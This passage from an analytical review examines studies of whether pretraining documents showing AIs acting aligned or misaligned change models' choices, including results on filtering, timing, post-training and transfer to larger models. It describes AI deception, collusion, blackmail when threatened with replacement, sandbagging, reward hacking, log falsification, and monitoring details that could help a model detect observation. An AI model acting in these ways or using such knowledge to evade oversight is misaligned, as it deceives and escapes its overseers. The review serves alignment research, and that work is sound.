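The diffuse-prior account could instead refer to the balance of good and bad behaviour within text about AI, as in the invented corpus of 500 billion tokens. This version makes a prediction that one can check against the results. Suppose that the natural corpus has N billion tokens of relevant text about AI, that the AI behaves badly in a fraction s of it, and that the model's misalignment rate equals that fraction. Adding 5 billion aligned tokens should then change the rate to

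sN / (N + 5)

and adding 5 billion misaligned tokens should change it to

(sN + 5) / (N + 5)

The unfiltered model's Article rate gives an s of 0.447. N has to be about 1.3 to match the result for the aligned documents and about 40 to match the result for the misaligned documents.

| Documents added | Measured rate | Predicted if N is 1.3 | Predicted if N is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 45% |
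| Aligned | 9% | 9% | 40% |
| Misaligned | 51% | 89% | 51% |

Either value of N is possible, since the filter removed 46.5 billion tokens in pretraining, but no single value fits both results. If 5 billion aligned tokens were enough to swamp the relevant text, 5 billion misaligned tokens should have been enough too. Whatever the value of N, the formula matches both results only if an aligned token counts about 30 times as much as a misaligned one.

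A narrower share therefore helps explain how 1% of the tokens can have a large effect, but not why the effect depends so much on which set of documents is added. One possible reason is that the two sets are not true opposites. The sample misaligned documents often treat the AI's conduct as a problem to solve. One is a mock research paper in which an AI monitor hides a security flaw, and its abstract refers to "mitigation strategies". Another, a news report about AIs plotting together, recommends stronger oversight. A model could learn from such text that AIs do these things, but also that doing them is a mistake.

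The multiple-choice format may also favour the aligned option. The ordinary exam questions in midtraining teach a model to pick the correct answer, and most readers would consider the aligned action correct in these scenarios. This could help explain why the model with misaligned documents became substantially less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The result surprised Tice and colleagues, who found no obvious error in their setup that would explain it. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because adding the misaligned documents only in midtraining, alongside the same exam questions, raised the misalignment rate to 67%.

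### Filtering and its drawbacks

The filtered model's lower rates are the study's main evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models choose misaligned actions more often. The diffuse-prior account makes no clear prediction for this model, which was trained on hardly any text about AI and presumably relied on what it had learned about how people behave in similar situations.

Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering helped less than the aligned documents because the filtered model had seen few or no examples of AIs in high-stakes situations. It had probably learned little about why an AI might be tempted to deceive its developers, while the aligned documents describe that temptation and show the AI resisting it. The paper compares this to findings by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, whose models benefited from some exposure to toxic or harmful material.

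When they filtered the data as well as adding the aligned documents, the Article rate was 4.2%, down from 9.2% with the documents alone. They call this gain marginal and not worth the trouble of filtering. The gain looks small partly because the rate was already low. Proportionally, filtering helped about as much with the documents as without them. On the Article questions, it cut the odds of a misaligned choice by 45% without the documents and by 57% with them. On the Textbook questions, it cut the odds by 58% without them and by 34% with them.

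The researchers have other reasons for not recommending a filter on text about AI. In replies to readers of an early draft, they said they expected such a filter to make a model much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful for automating safety research or advising policymakers and the public about the risks.

Filtering could also cause problems later in training. A model that has never read about reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way its designers did not intend, may be less likely to try it during reinforcement learning. But if the model discovers reward hacking anyway, it has less information for recognising the behaviour as unwanted, and training on that behaviour might affect its conduct more widely. The experiment did not test this.

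Narrower filters still have a use, according to the paper. They could remove, for example, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model work out when someone is watching.

### Stories about admirable AIs

Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of the kind of stories that Marks and colleagues recommend. They added the stories to the midtraining data of models whose training data they had filtered to remove other text about AI.

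The first collection has 5,219 works of public-domain fiction (881 million tokens), rewritten to include a good AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The second has 28,872 stories (346 million tokens) whose hero is a virtuous entity that follows a written list of principles. The entity's name is a new token that appears nowhere else in the corpus. For this collection, the researchers also tested the model by telling it that it was the entity instead of an AI.

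Both collections had a much smaller effect than the short scenario documents. About 500 million tokens of those documents lowered the filtered model's Article rate to 2.3%. Still, the model that learned about the new entity chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model when prompted to act as that entity. This is some evidence that pretraining text can shape how a model plays a character other than an AI assistant.

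The larger collection of stories had more tokens than the scenario documents but a much smaller effect, so the number of tokens is evidently a poor measure of dose here. One reason may be that most of a novel is about its plot, setting and other characters. The researchers guess that the stories about the new entity contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description per token of how it should behave. If so, their 346 million tokens contain about as much of this description as 17 million tokens of the scenario documents.

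But the scenario documents were also much closer to the test, because they describe the same situations as the Article questions. This could account for most of the difference. A story about a loyal companion on a raft gives a model little information about what to do with a security hole in a data centre, and a small model might not make the connection even if a larger one would.

Fiction itself may not be the problem, because the scenario documents include passages of science fiction and film summaries. The paper doesn't report the effect of each form separately. Researchers could separate the effects of density and similarity to the test by comparing long stories with short reports about the same scenarios. Tice and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind for the new entity, using documents from the same source as their main set. Until someone runs it, the result is evidence against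 adding good role models regardless of setting, but not against adding stories about the situations that worry developers.

### Personality tests

Tice and colleagues tested whether the documents affected more than high-stakes choices by giving the base models TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions about personality. It covers the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one question, a person asks the AI whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as revenge. Two of the four answers show a high level of the trait being tested and two show a low level, so chance is again 50%.

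The model with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned documents. On the Big Five, the models hardly differed. The researchers conclude that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. (One of their captions gives the lowest dark-triad scores to a filtered model with misaligned documents. This is probably a labelling error, since they describe no such model elsewhere.)

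The filtered model scored higher on the dark traits than the unfiltered one, and its Big Five scores were closer to 50%. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, which would make its answers more random.

That explanation doesn't fit the misalignment result. If removing AI text had only made the model guess more, its misalignment rate would have moved towards 50%, but it fell from 45% to 31%. Ordinary text about AI may portray AIs as polite when they answer someone's question, but as scheming when power or shutdown is at stake. Removing all of it would then make a model score worse on the personality test and better on the misalignment test. This would be consistent with a version of the diffuse-prior account with very narrow contexts, but nobody predicted it.

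### Answers close to chance

The rates of 45% and 51% are hard to interpret because they are close to the 50% that guessing would give. A rate of 45% could mean that the model firmly prefers the misaligned action in 45% of the scenarios, or that it has little preference in any of them.

The test can clearly detect a preference, since the aligned documents lowered the rate to 9% and the misaligned documents raised it to 67% when they were added only in midtraining. But the model trained on misaligned documents throughout scored 51%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and the unfiltered model still chose the aligned action more often than not. The results therefore suggest that ordinary text about AI weakens a model's preference for aligned actions rather than creating a preference for misaligned ones.

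Some of the models may also have been bad at two-option questions in general, which could have contributed to the 51%. After post-training, the model trained with misaligned documents scored only 54% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and the model trained with aligned documents scored 55%, compared with 66% for the unfiltered model. However, the model trained with aligned documents had a rate of 9% despite the same weakness.

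The order of the options is another source of distortion, and the unfiltered model had the strongest order bias of all the base models. Asking each question in both orders only partly solves this. Suppose that a model decides by position on a fraction β of the questions and by content on the rest, and that it picks the misaligned action on a fraction m of those. Averaged over both orders, its misalignment rate is

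β/2 + (1 − β)m

The bias no longer favours either action, but it still moves the rate towards 50%. The unfiltered model could therefore look more misaligned than the filtered one only because position affected its choices more.

Position bias could explain the whole gap only if it were very strong. Position would have to decide 72% of the unfiltered model's answers for its underlying preference to match the filtered model's measured 31%. If the model always chose the first option in those cases, it would choose that option 86% of the time overall. Tice and colleagues report that, for most prompts, their base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, position would decide 20% of answers (β = 0.2), and the underlying preference m would be 43%, close to the measured 45%.

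Guessing unrelated to position would also pull the rate towards 50%, and a check for order bias would not detect it. A better check would be whether the model gives the same answer to a question in all eight versions. The published standard errors don't show this, because they measure how much the average rate varies between versions.

### Documents based on the test

The most serious objection to the result for aligned documents is that the researchers wrote those documents from the test questions. For each Article question, the model had been trained on thousands of documents in which an AI faced nearly the same choice and took the aligned action. Its answers could reflect recall of these documents more than a disposition, especially since the documents explain what the AI did and why.

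The researchers reply mainly with the Textbook questions. The rate on these questions fell from 40% to 6%, although no document described their scenarios, so the model can't have only memorised particular answers. But the two sets of questions are very similar. A single model wrote both for the same purpose, and they share many themes, such as deception, oversight and self-preservation.

The two sets of questions also have similar answers. The paper's tables list 40 sample questions, and in 18 of them the aligned option has the AI report or flag something to people. A model that had learned from millions of documents that AIs report problems could do well on both sets without learning much else. Reporting problems is part of what developers want, and a model that reliably did so would be safer in some respects. But a stronger test would use scenarios written by other people in which the aligned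 action is less familiar.

Tice and colleagues also checked the test itself. GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. When the researchers fine-tuned their own models on harmful advice, which is known to cause wider misbehaviour, the models' misalignment rates on the test rose substantially.

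These checks show that a strong model can tell the aligned option from the misaligned one, and that the test responds to at least one other kind of misalignment. A base model with 6.9 billion parameters may still understand the scenarios less well. Some of the labels are debatable. In one of the few questions where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the label, the action labeled misaligned is keeping a system prompt confidential, as the AI's instructions require.

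Choosing an action from a list is also very different from taking it. The researchers acknowledge that realistic tests would involve long tasks and tool use, which these models can't manage. The most dangerous kind of misalignment also may not come from reading about misalignment at all. More power helps with nearly any goal, so a capable agent might discover on its own that seeking power is useful. In that case, aligned documents might remove the early signs of misalignment in weak models without preventing it in strong ones. The study can't settle this because it measures only what a small model predicts an AI would do.

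### One run and one dose

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. They cite research suggesting that results vary little with the random starting point, but their own results on other tests suggest that single runs can differ considerably. After post-training, the model trained with aligned documents scored 74% on ARC Easy, a test of school science, compared with 85% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with both filtered data and aligned documents scored 84%. If the aligned documents had caused the drop, both models trained with them should probably have scored lower.

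Variation of this kind is unlikely to explain a 36-point fall in the misalignment rate, but it could easily explain a 6-point rise. The unfiltered model adds to the uncertainty because the researchers took it from *Deep Ignorance* instead of pretraining it for this study, and every comparison with the control depends on it.

Comparing the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents directly is safer and does not depend on how the control behaves. Both had the same amount of added text, from the same generators, about the same scenarios, but they differ by 42 points on the Article questions and 34 on the Textbook questions. This is the study's best evidence that the AI behavior portrayed in a corpus can affect a model's choices. OpenAI has since tested the same documents on a larger model.

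The study provides little evidence about how the effect changes with the amount of added documents, because it tested only one amount of aligned documents and one of misaligned documents when adding them throughout training. The aligned documents might have worked nearly as well at a tenth of the amount. The misaligned ones might have had a large effect at several times the amount, or none at any amount.

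## When the AI documents are added, and what post-training leaves of them

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents late, after the same pretraining as the unfiltered control. In one pair, each model received 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining only, one from misaligned documents and the other from aligned documents. Another pair went through ordinary midtraining and then trained on a final billion tokens, half of them the same synthetic tokens and half text repeated from midtraining.

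The last two columns of the table give the base models' misalignment rates on the Article questions, where the unfiltered model scored 44.7%.

| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Share of all tokens | Share of last stage | Rate, misaligned documents | Rate, aligned documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5B | 1% | 1% | 50.8% | 9.2% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5B | 0.09% | 1% | 67.2% | 6.0% |
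| In the final stretch only | 0.5B | 0.09% | 50% | 73.5% | 0.9% |

The documents had the largest effect when they were added in a final stretch of training. Those models trained on 551 billion tokens in total (500 + 50 + 1), and the 0.5 billion synthetic tokens were 0.09% of that total but half of the last billion. The models with documents throughout trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens, but their rates moved less in both directions. The Textbook questions give the same ranking. From the smallest effect to the largest, the rates were 40%, 60% and 68% for misaligned documents and 6%, 4% and 1% for aligned ones.

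This is strong evidence against the prediction that order matters little, and it agrees with the pronoun experiment, in which the last 7% of training reversed a gender association. It doesn't support the few-documents account, because 500 million tokens is still nearly 700,000 documents.

The extra effect of the final stretch could come from the position of the documents, their concentration or the renewed learning rate. The learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of midtraining, and the researchers raised it again to three quarters of its pretraining peak. They also had no control model trained on only ordinary text in the final stretch. Comparing the aligned and misaligned models with each other avoids the need for that control, since both had the same schedule. The two differ by 42 points when the documents are added throughout, 61 when they are added in midtraining and 73 when they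 are added in the final stretch.

### Would a recency-weighted share help?

A defender of the diffuse-prior account could reply that a model follows the balance of the text it has read recently. Let a(t) be the amount of relevant text about AI at time t in training, b(t) the part of it in which the AI behaves badly, and w(t) a weight that grows over time. The misalignment rate would then follow

S = Σ w(t) b(t) / Σ w(t) a(t)

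If w is constant, this is the ordinary share. If w rises steeply enough, 0.09% of the tokens can dominate the sum.

The weights need some independent support, since otherwise one could choose them to fit nearly any result. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, start from the way AdamW, the usual training algorithm, changes a model. At every step it shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is called weight decay, and adds an update. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

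cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

Here η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step. An update contributes more to the final weights if the learning rate was high at the time and if weight decay shrank it little afterwards.

These weights favour recent text only mildly in this case. If Tice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, midtraining gets about 13% of the weight for 9% of the tokens, and the final stretch gets 0.27% for 0.18% of the tokens. The synthetic documents would have a weight of about 0.9% when spread throughout and a little over 0.1% in either late position, so the weights put these positions in the wrong order.

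Bergsma and colleagues found that the weights alone overstate the effect of early text, because later training moves the parameters and early updates lose their effect, so they add a correction that discounts early steps further. Even with this discount, the best place for valuable text can still be before the end of training. They trained models of 610 million parameters, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of training each time. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the text was before the drop. The advantage of later text therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on time, which makes the renewed learning rate in the final stretch harder to dismiss.

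A more serious problem is that no choice of weights fits all three placements. The models with documents throughout received the same synthetic text in midtraining as the midtraining-only models, plus 5 billion tokens before that. If no weight is negative, the earlier documents can only push S further in the same direction. The model with misaligned documents throughout should therefore have a rate of at least 67%, but its rate was 51%. The model with aligned documents throughout should have a rate of at most 6%, but its rate was 9%. The 3-point discrepancy for the aligned model is small enough to be chance in single runs, but the discrepancy for the misaligned model is 16 points.

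Weighting recent text more heavily also doesn't remove the asymmetry between aligned and misaligned documents. For documents spread throughout training, an aligned token had to count about 30 times as much as a misaligned one. The same formula gives a ratio of about 9 for midtraining and 45 for the final stretch. A recency-weighted share can explain why a small amount of late text has a large effect, but the account would also have to let a document's effect depend on what the model has already read.

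### Rates during midtraining

Tice and colleagues tested the models every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about every 8.4 billion tokens. Most models reached their final misalignment rates fairly early, which the researchers take as some evidence that much less synthetic data would have been enough. By the first checkpoint, the midtraining-only models had been trained on about 84 million synthetic tokens.

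An early plateau is hard to interpret, however. The documents made up 1% of the text throughout midtraining, so a model whose behavior depends on their share of its recent text would also level off. The learning rate was falling too. The first 2,000 steps were a sixth of midtraining but accounted for about a third of the learning rate summed over all steps, so later documents could change the model less.

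The model with misaligned documents throughout may have ended up less misaligned than the midtraining-only model because of its unexplained early fall in misalignment. Both models went through many changes at once in midtraining, including longer passages, better text, a higher learning rate and the first exam questions. They were also trained on the same misaligned documents in that stage, but the midtraining-only model became more misaligned. The two models differed in the data they were trained on before midtraining.

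The model with documents throughout may already have learned to treat reports of misbehaving AIs as a separate kind of text, with little bearing on how to answer an exam question. The other model first saw both kinds of text together and may have connected them more. Nobody has tested this explanation. The fall may also look larger than it was, because the starting rate comes from a model that had not yet been trained on the multiple-choice format.

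### After post-training

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The next table compares their Article rates before and after. The three columns on the right differ in the system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the question.

| Documents added | Base model | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | Helpful, honest and harmless |
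|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| None, AI text removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, final stretch | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
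| Aligned, final stretch | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Post-training reduced the effect of the documents but did not remove it. With no system prompt, the gap between models trained on aligned and misaligned documents was 14 points when the documents were added throughout training, 20 when they were added in midtraining, and 31 when they were added in the final stretch. The first two gaps are about a third of the gap between the corresponding base models, and the last is about two fifths.

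The ranking by timing no longer holds, at least for aligned documents. Adding them throughout gave the lowest rate without a system prompt, but adding them in the final stretch gave a rate only 2 points higher, too small a difference to rank the two. Midtraining was clearly worse than both, although those models were trained on the same 500 million synthetic tokens as the final-stretch models. For a developer who already has a finished base model, the final stretch looks like a good option because it needs only about a tenth of the synthetic text used when documents are added throughout.

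Post-training made all three models trained on aligned documents more misaligned, by 4 points when the documents were included throughout training and by 14 to 18 points when they were added late. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter. The documents concern deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concern toxic content and requests for dangerous help. If so, post-training diluted the effect of the documents rather than contradicting them, and the models trained on fewer of them lost more of that effect.

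The system prompt had the largest effect on the unfiltered model, whose rate rose from 35% to 41% when the prompt told it that it was an AI assistant. The same prompt hardly changed the rate of the model trained without AI text, so the gap between the two widened from 4 points to 10. This would be expected if ordinary text about AI does harm by shaping what the model associates with being an AI. The base models' questions also began by saying that the model is an AI, so the closest comparison is with the prompted rate, which shows post-training lowering the unfiltered model's rate by only 4 points.

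None of these models went through reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues took much of their recipe from OLMo 3 7B, an open model with fuller post-training, which scored 15% on this test without any of the synthetic documents. The score shows that a developer can reach that rate by other means, but OLMo 3 7B differs from their models in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

### When misaligned documents help

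The oddest result is that the model with misaligned documents throughout scored 27%, 8 points better than the unfiltered model. The difference grows to 14 points when the system prompt mentions an AI assistant and to 13 when it specifies a helpful, honest and harmless one, so it does not depend on a single prompt.

Tice and colleagues suggest, as Li and colleagues did for their 4chan results, that a model represents bad behaviour more distinctly after reading a lot of it, which makes the behaviour easier to suppress. The critical tone of many of the documents may also help.

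But the models given misaligned documents late ended up about 10 points worse than the unfiltered one. If exposure to misbehaviour is what helps, 500 million tokens of it late in training evidently isn't enough. The model with documents throughout was trained on eleven times as many, starting much earlier, so either the amount or the timing could be responsible. Its rate had also begun to fall in midtraining, before any safety training. Whatever caused that fall may have continued during supervised fine-tuning, because that stage included the same exam questions in the form of conversations.

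Researchers could check the explanation fairly directly by asking each post-trained model which option a misaligned AI would choose, as Tice and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. If reading about misconduct gave the model a clearer idea of it, the model trained with the documents throughout should answer more accurately than the unfiltered one. The first step, though, should be to repeat the training runs, because each condition had only one.

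### Further fine-tuning

Some earlier work suggested that models drift back towards their pretraining tendencies when training continues. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models kept roughly the rates they had after post-training. Drift would have been easy to see in the model with misaligned documents throughout, because post-training had lowered its rate by 24 points.

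That is encouraging, but the test was mild because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions and neither kind of data has much to do with deception or power.

Adding aligned documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports, and GPT-4o scored their answers to open-ended questions. All four became broadly misaligned after each kind of advice, and none was consistently more resistant. After training on the financial advice, the model with aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The models from Maini and colleagues also behaved better by default but were no more resistant to harmful retraining.

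A few conflicting examples in fine-tuning can make a model mostly stop following rules it learned in midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit lead to the same choice. In tests where the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit.

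This looks like an extreme case of recency, but the share counted only among relevant examples matters here too. Only 2% of the examples gave any information about which motive to follow, and all of those favoured profit.

The type of post-training also mattered. With a smaller model, Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They ran most conditions only once and the setting is artificial, but the result is a reason not to assume that the effects Tice and colleagues measured would survive reinforcement learning.

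### Does an early start last longer?

Researchers have reasons to expect either early or late text to have the stronger effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added its documents late, mentions that what was learned last may be more salient to a model, but that mixing the documents in throughout might have worked better. For specialist knowledge, there is some evidence for starting early. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models learned chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs better, and forgot less of everything else, when the specialist text was also a small part of pretraining and not only in fine-tuning.

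*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines when to add safety material to pretraining data. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten web pages and refusal dialogues from Maini and colleagues. The models trained only on safe text at first, and the researchers added the safety material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. In one set of models, they also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages. They measured how often each model produced harmful content.

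Including the material from the beginning had some benefits. Models trained this way separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their internal activity. They were also the safest with SafeBeam, a method that generates several continuations in parallel and drops those where the harm tag is likely to come next. A model that has seen the tag throughout training probably predicts it more reliably.

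With ordinary sampling, however, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models, both before and after instruction training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the best start was at around 20%. Even with SafeBeam, a delayed start worked better when attackers optimised a string of characters to break each model's safeguards. The best starting point therefore depended on the sampling method, the later training and the type of attack.

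The results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. Sam and colleagues changed when the safety material began, but it always continued to the end of training. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training, so every model that received the material had trained on plenty of it recently. Tice and colleagues compared adding documents throughout training with adding them only in the last 9% or the last 0.2%. The studies also measured different outcomes. One tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other tested whether they choose an honest action when deception would be advantageous. In both studies, longer exposure didn't reliably produce a larger effect in a base model.

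In both studies, models that started earlier also received more of the added text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoids this problem. The researchers used a language model to write short first-person comments, in the voice of the desired assistant, on about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model learned to predict these comments throughout pretraining, while another learned to predict the same comments only in midtraining. Both then had the same post-training.

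Starting early worked better for values. On two-option dilemmas with one risky choice, the model with comments throughout scored 19 points higher than the midtraining-only model, which did no better than a model without comments. This advantage remained after further training on chemistry. Adding comments only in midtraining worked at least as well for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about timing from the same models, depending on whether they measure refusals or choices.

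The midtraining-only result still seems at odds with Tice and colleagues, whose late documents had large effects on a similar test. One likely reason is that their documents describe an AI making nearly the same choices as in the test, while the comments were about ordinary web pages and never targeted the dilemmas. Late text may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar scenarios, but applying values to new ones may take longer exposure. The gain on the dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training data matched the style of the comments.

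It is unclear how this would change in larger models. The early advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. However, *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that in models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, early training on one kind of text made it harder to learn another kind later, and that this effect was weaker in the larger models. If that trend continues, large models should learn more easily from late text, whatever the early text has taught them, which could reduce the early advantage.

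## Tests of such documents on a larger model and on another value

Tice and colleagues trained small models without reinforcement learning, so their results may not carry over to the assistants people use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model about as large as o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

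The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the aligned action, and another on the same number of documents in which an AI chooses the misaligned action. The third, the baseline, skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

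The documents were the only text in their stage of training, so they were more concentrated than in the final stretch of training in the original study. But they probably made up a far smaller share of all the training text. If pretraining covered 10 trillion tokens, they were 0.003% of the total, compared with 0.09% for the documents that Tice and colleagues added late.

### Multiple choice, chat and agents

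On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the model trained with aligned documents chose the aligned action most often, followed by the baseline and then the model trained with misaligned documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the Textbook questions, whose scenarios none of the documents describe. All three models chose the aligned action far more often than the earlier models did, which left less room for the aligned documents to help.

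The researchers then ran seven conversational tests. One checked replies against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another continued real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from points that reliably led to deception, and a second model searched the chain of thought for signs of deception. In a third test, the model was threatened with replacement and had a chance to blackmail someone.

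The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five of the seven tests. The aligned documents worked better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned ones on a benchmark of hard moral trade-offs in fields such as health and law. Neither model scored below the baseline on any test, and the documents made a substantial difference on the blackmail and moral trade-off tests.

The last group of tests has the model act as an agent. Some measure covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Others set impossible programming tasks, for instance by requiring a running time that no program could achieve, so a model can pass only by cheating. The model trained with aligned documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and of falsifying logs, but worst on a test of verifying long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

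Reinforcement learning affected scores on these less familiar tests more than the documents did. Reinforcement learning included no safety training, but scores on every chat test except blackmail rose as it went on.

Each version comes from a single run, so the ranking on any one test is weak evidence. Chance is a less likely explanation for the lack of a consistent gap between the two sets of documents across so many tests. This result is consistent with the original study, which had no tests of agents and found its large effects on questions close to the documents.

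### Salience

The model did not become worse after training on 230,000 stories of misbehaving AIs, which suggests that it does not simply copy the conduct it reads about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more salient, meaning that the topic comes up more readily in the model's processing, and that this helped regardless of how the AI in the story acted. The researchers also suggest that when alignment failures are salient to a model, it may need fewer examples to learn good conduct in reinforcement learning. They compare this to the benefits of 4chan posts and of rewritten harmful pages in the toxicity experiments, but say they have no good explanation.

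One can separate the two ideas with a little arithmetic. Let b be the misalignment rate of the baseline, a the rate with aligned documents and m the rate with misaligned documents. Then

shared effect = (a + m)/2 − b

directional effect = (m − a)/2

The shared effect is zero if a model only copies conduct and both sets are equally persuasive, and the directional effect is zero if only the topic matters.

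The rates from Tice and colleagues give mixed support for salience. When they added documents throughout training, the shared effect on the Article questions was −15 points both before and after post-training, while the directional effect shrank from 21 points to 7. When they added documents only in midtraining, which is closer to OpenAI's timing, the shared effect shrank from −8 points to almost nothing, and the directional effect fell from 31 to 10. Adding them in the final stretch gave a result in between.

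The filtering results also complicate the explanation that text about AI misconduct makes a model behave better by making the topic salient. If that were right, removing most text about AI should make the model behave worse. The filtered model scored worse on the personality test, but it chose the misaligned action less often than the control.

If the salience explanation is right, the diffuse-prior account relies on the wrong statistic, because the amount of text about AI misconduct would matter more than the balance of good and bad conduct within it. Influence could still be spread over very many documents, but nobody could predict a trait by counting how often the characters in them behave well or badly.

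The content of the documents could also explain the result if models learn the disapproval that many of the misaligned documents express, since both sets would then present deception as wrong. A third set that describes the same deception with approval would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Training on it should improve a model's conduct if salience caused the improvement, and worsen it if disapproval did.

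OpenAI's baseline also received no extra text, so the effect may not depend on the documents' topic. Training the baseline on 340 million tokens of machine-written prose about an unrelated subject would test this. The researchers say the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. They also note that 340 million tokens may be too few, that mixing the documents into pretraining might have a more lasting effect, and that other material, such as demonstrations or explanations of a developer's rules, might work better.

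### Bad conduct in a marked context

Documents about misbehaving AIs can also help by tying the misbehaviour to a particular situation. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. They trained an open Nvidia model of 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave harmfully in this mode and normally outside it, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After general assistant training, they fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt saying it was in quarantine mode. They then tested it without that prompt.

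The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning and prompts but none of the documents. Across six tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%, so the wording of the prompt alone does not explain the drop.

This fits a version of the diffuse-prior account in which context matters. The documents contain much bad behaviour by AIs, but almost all of it follows the quarantine marker, so a model that predicts them well should give it low probability elsewhere. But the method did not work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts resembling the quarantine prompt brought the bad behaviour back. A plain instruction to give harmful advice, used during fine-tuning, worked at least as well.

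### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* includes the kind of control that OpenAI's experiment lacked, and tests a value that ordinary safety training hardly addresses. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic reports, memos and articles. These present concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions practise because it leads to better results, but contain no instructions to care about animals. One memo to a planning commission cites invented research showing that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species.

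The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions, some of which do not mention animal welfare. In one, a farmer asks for help with the logistics of spraying 1,200 acres of corn against aphids. Another language model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer offers ways to reduce harm.

The main comparison is between a model trained on the documents and one trained on a set of questions with compassionate answers. The researchers trained both models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, and tested them during this training.

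| Further training | Documents | Questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The last difference is not statistically significant. The paper's list of contributions still claims an effect that survives later fine-tuning, but the abstract says, more accurately, that the advantage disappears.

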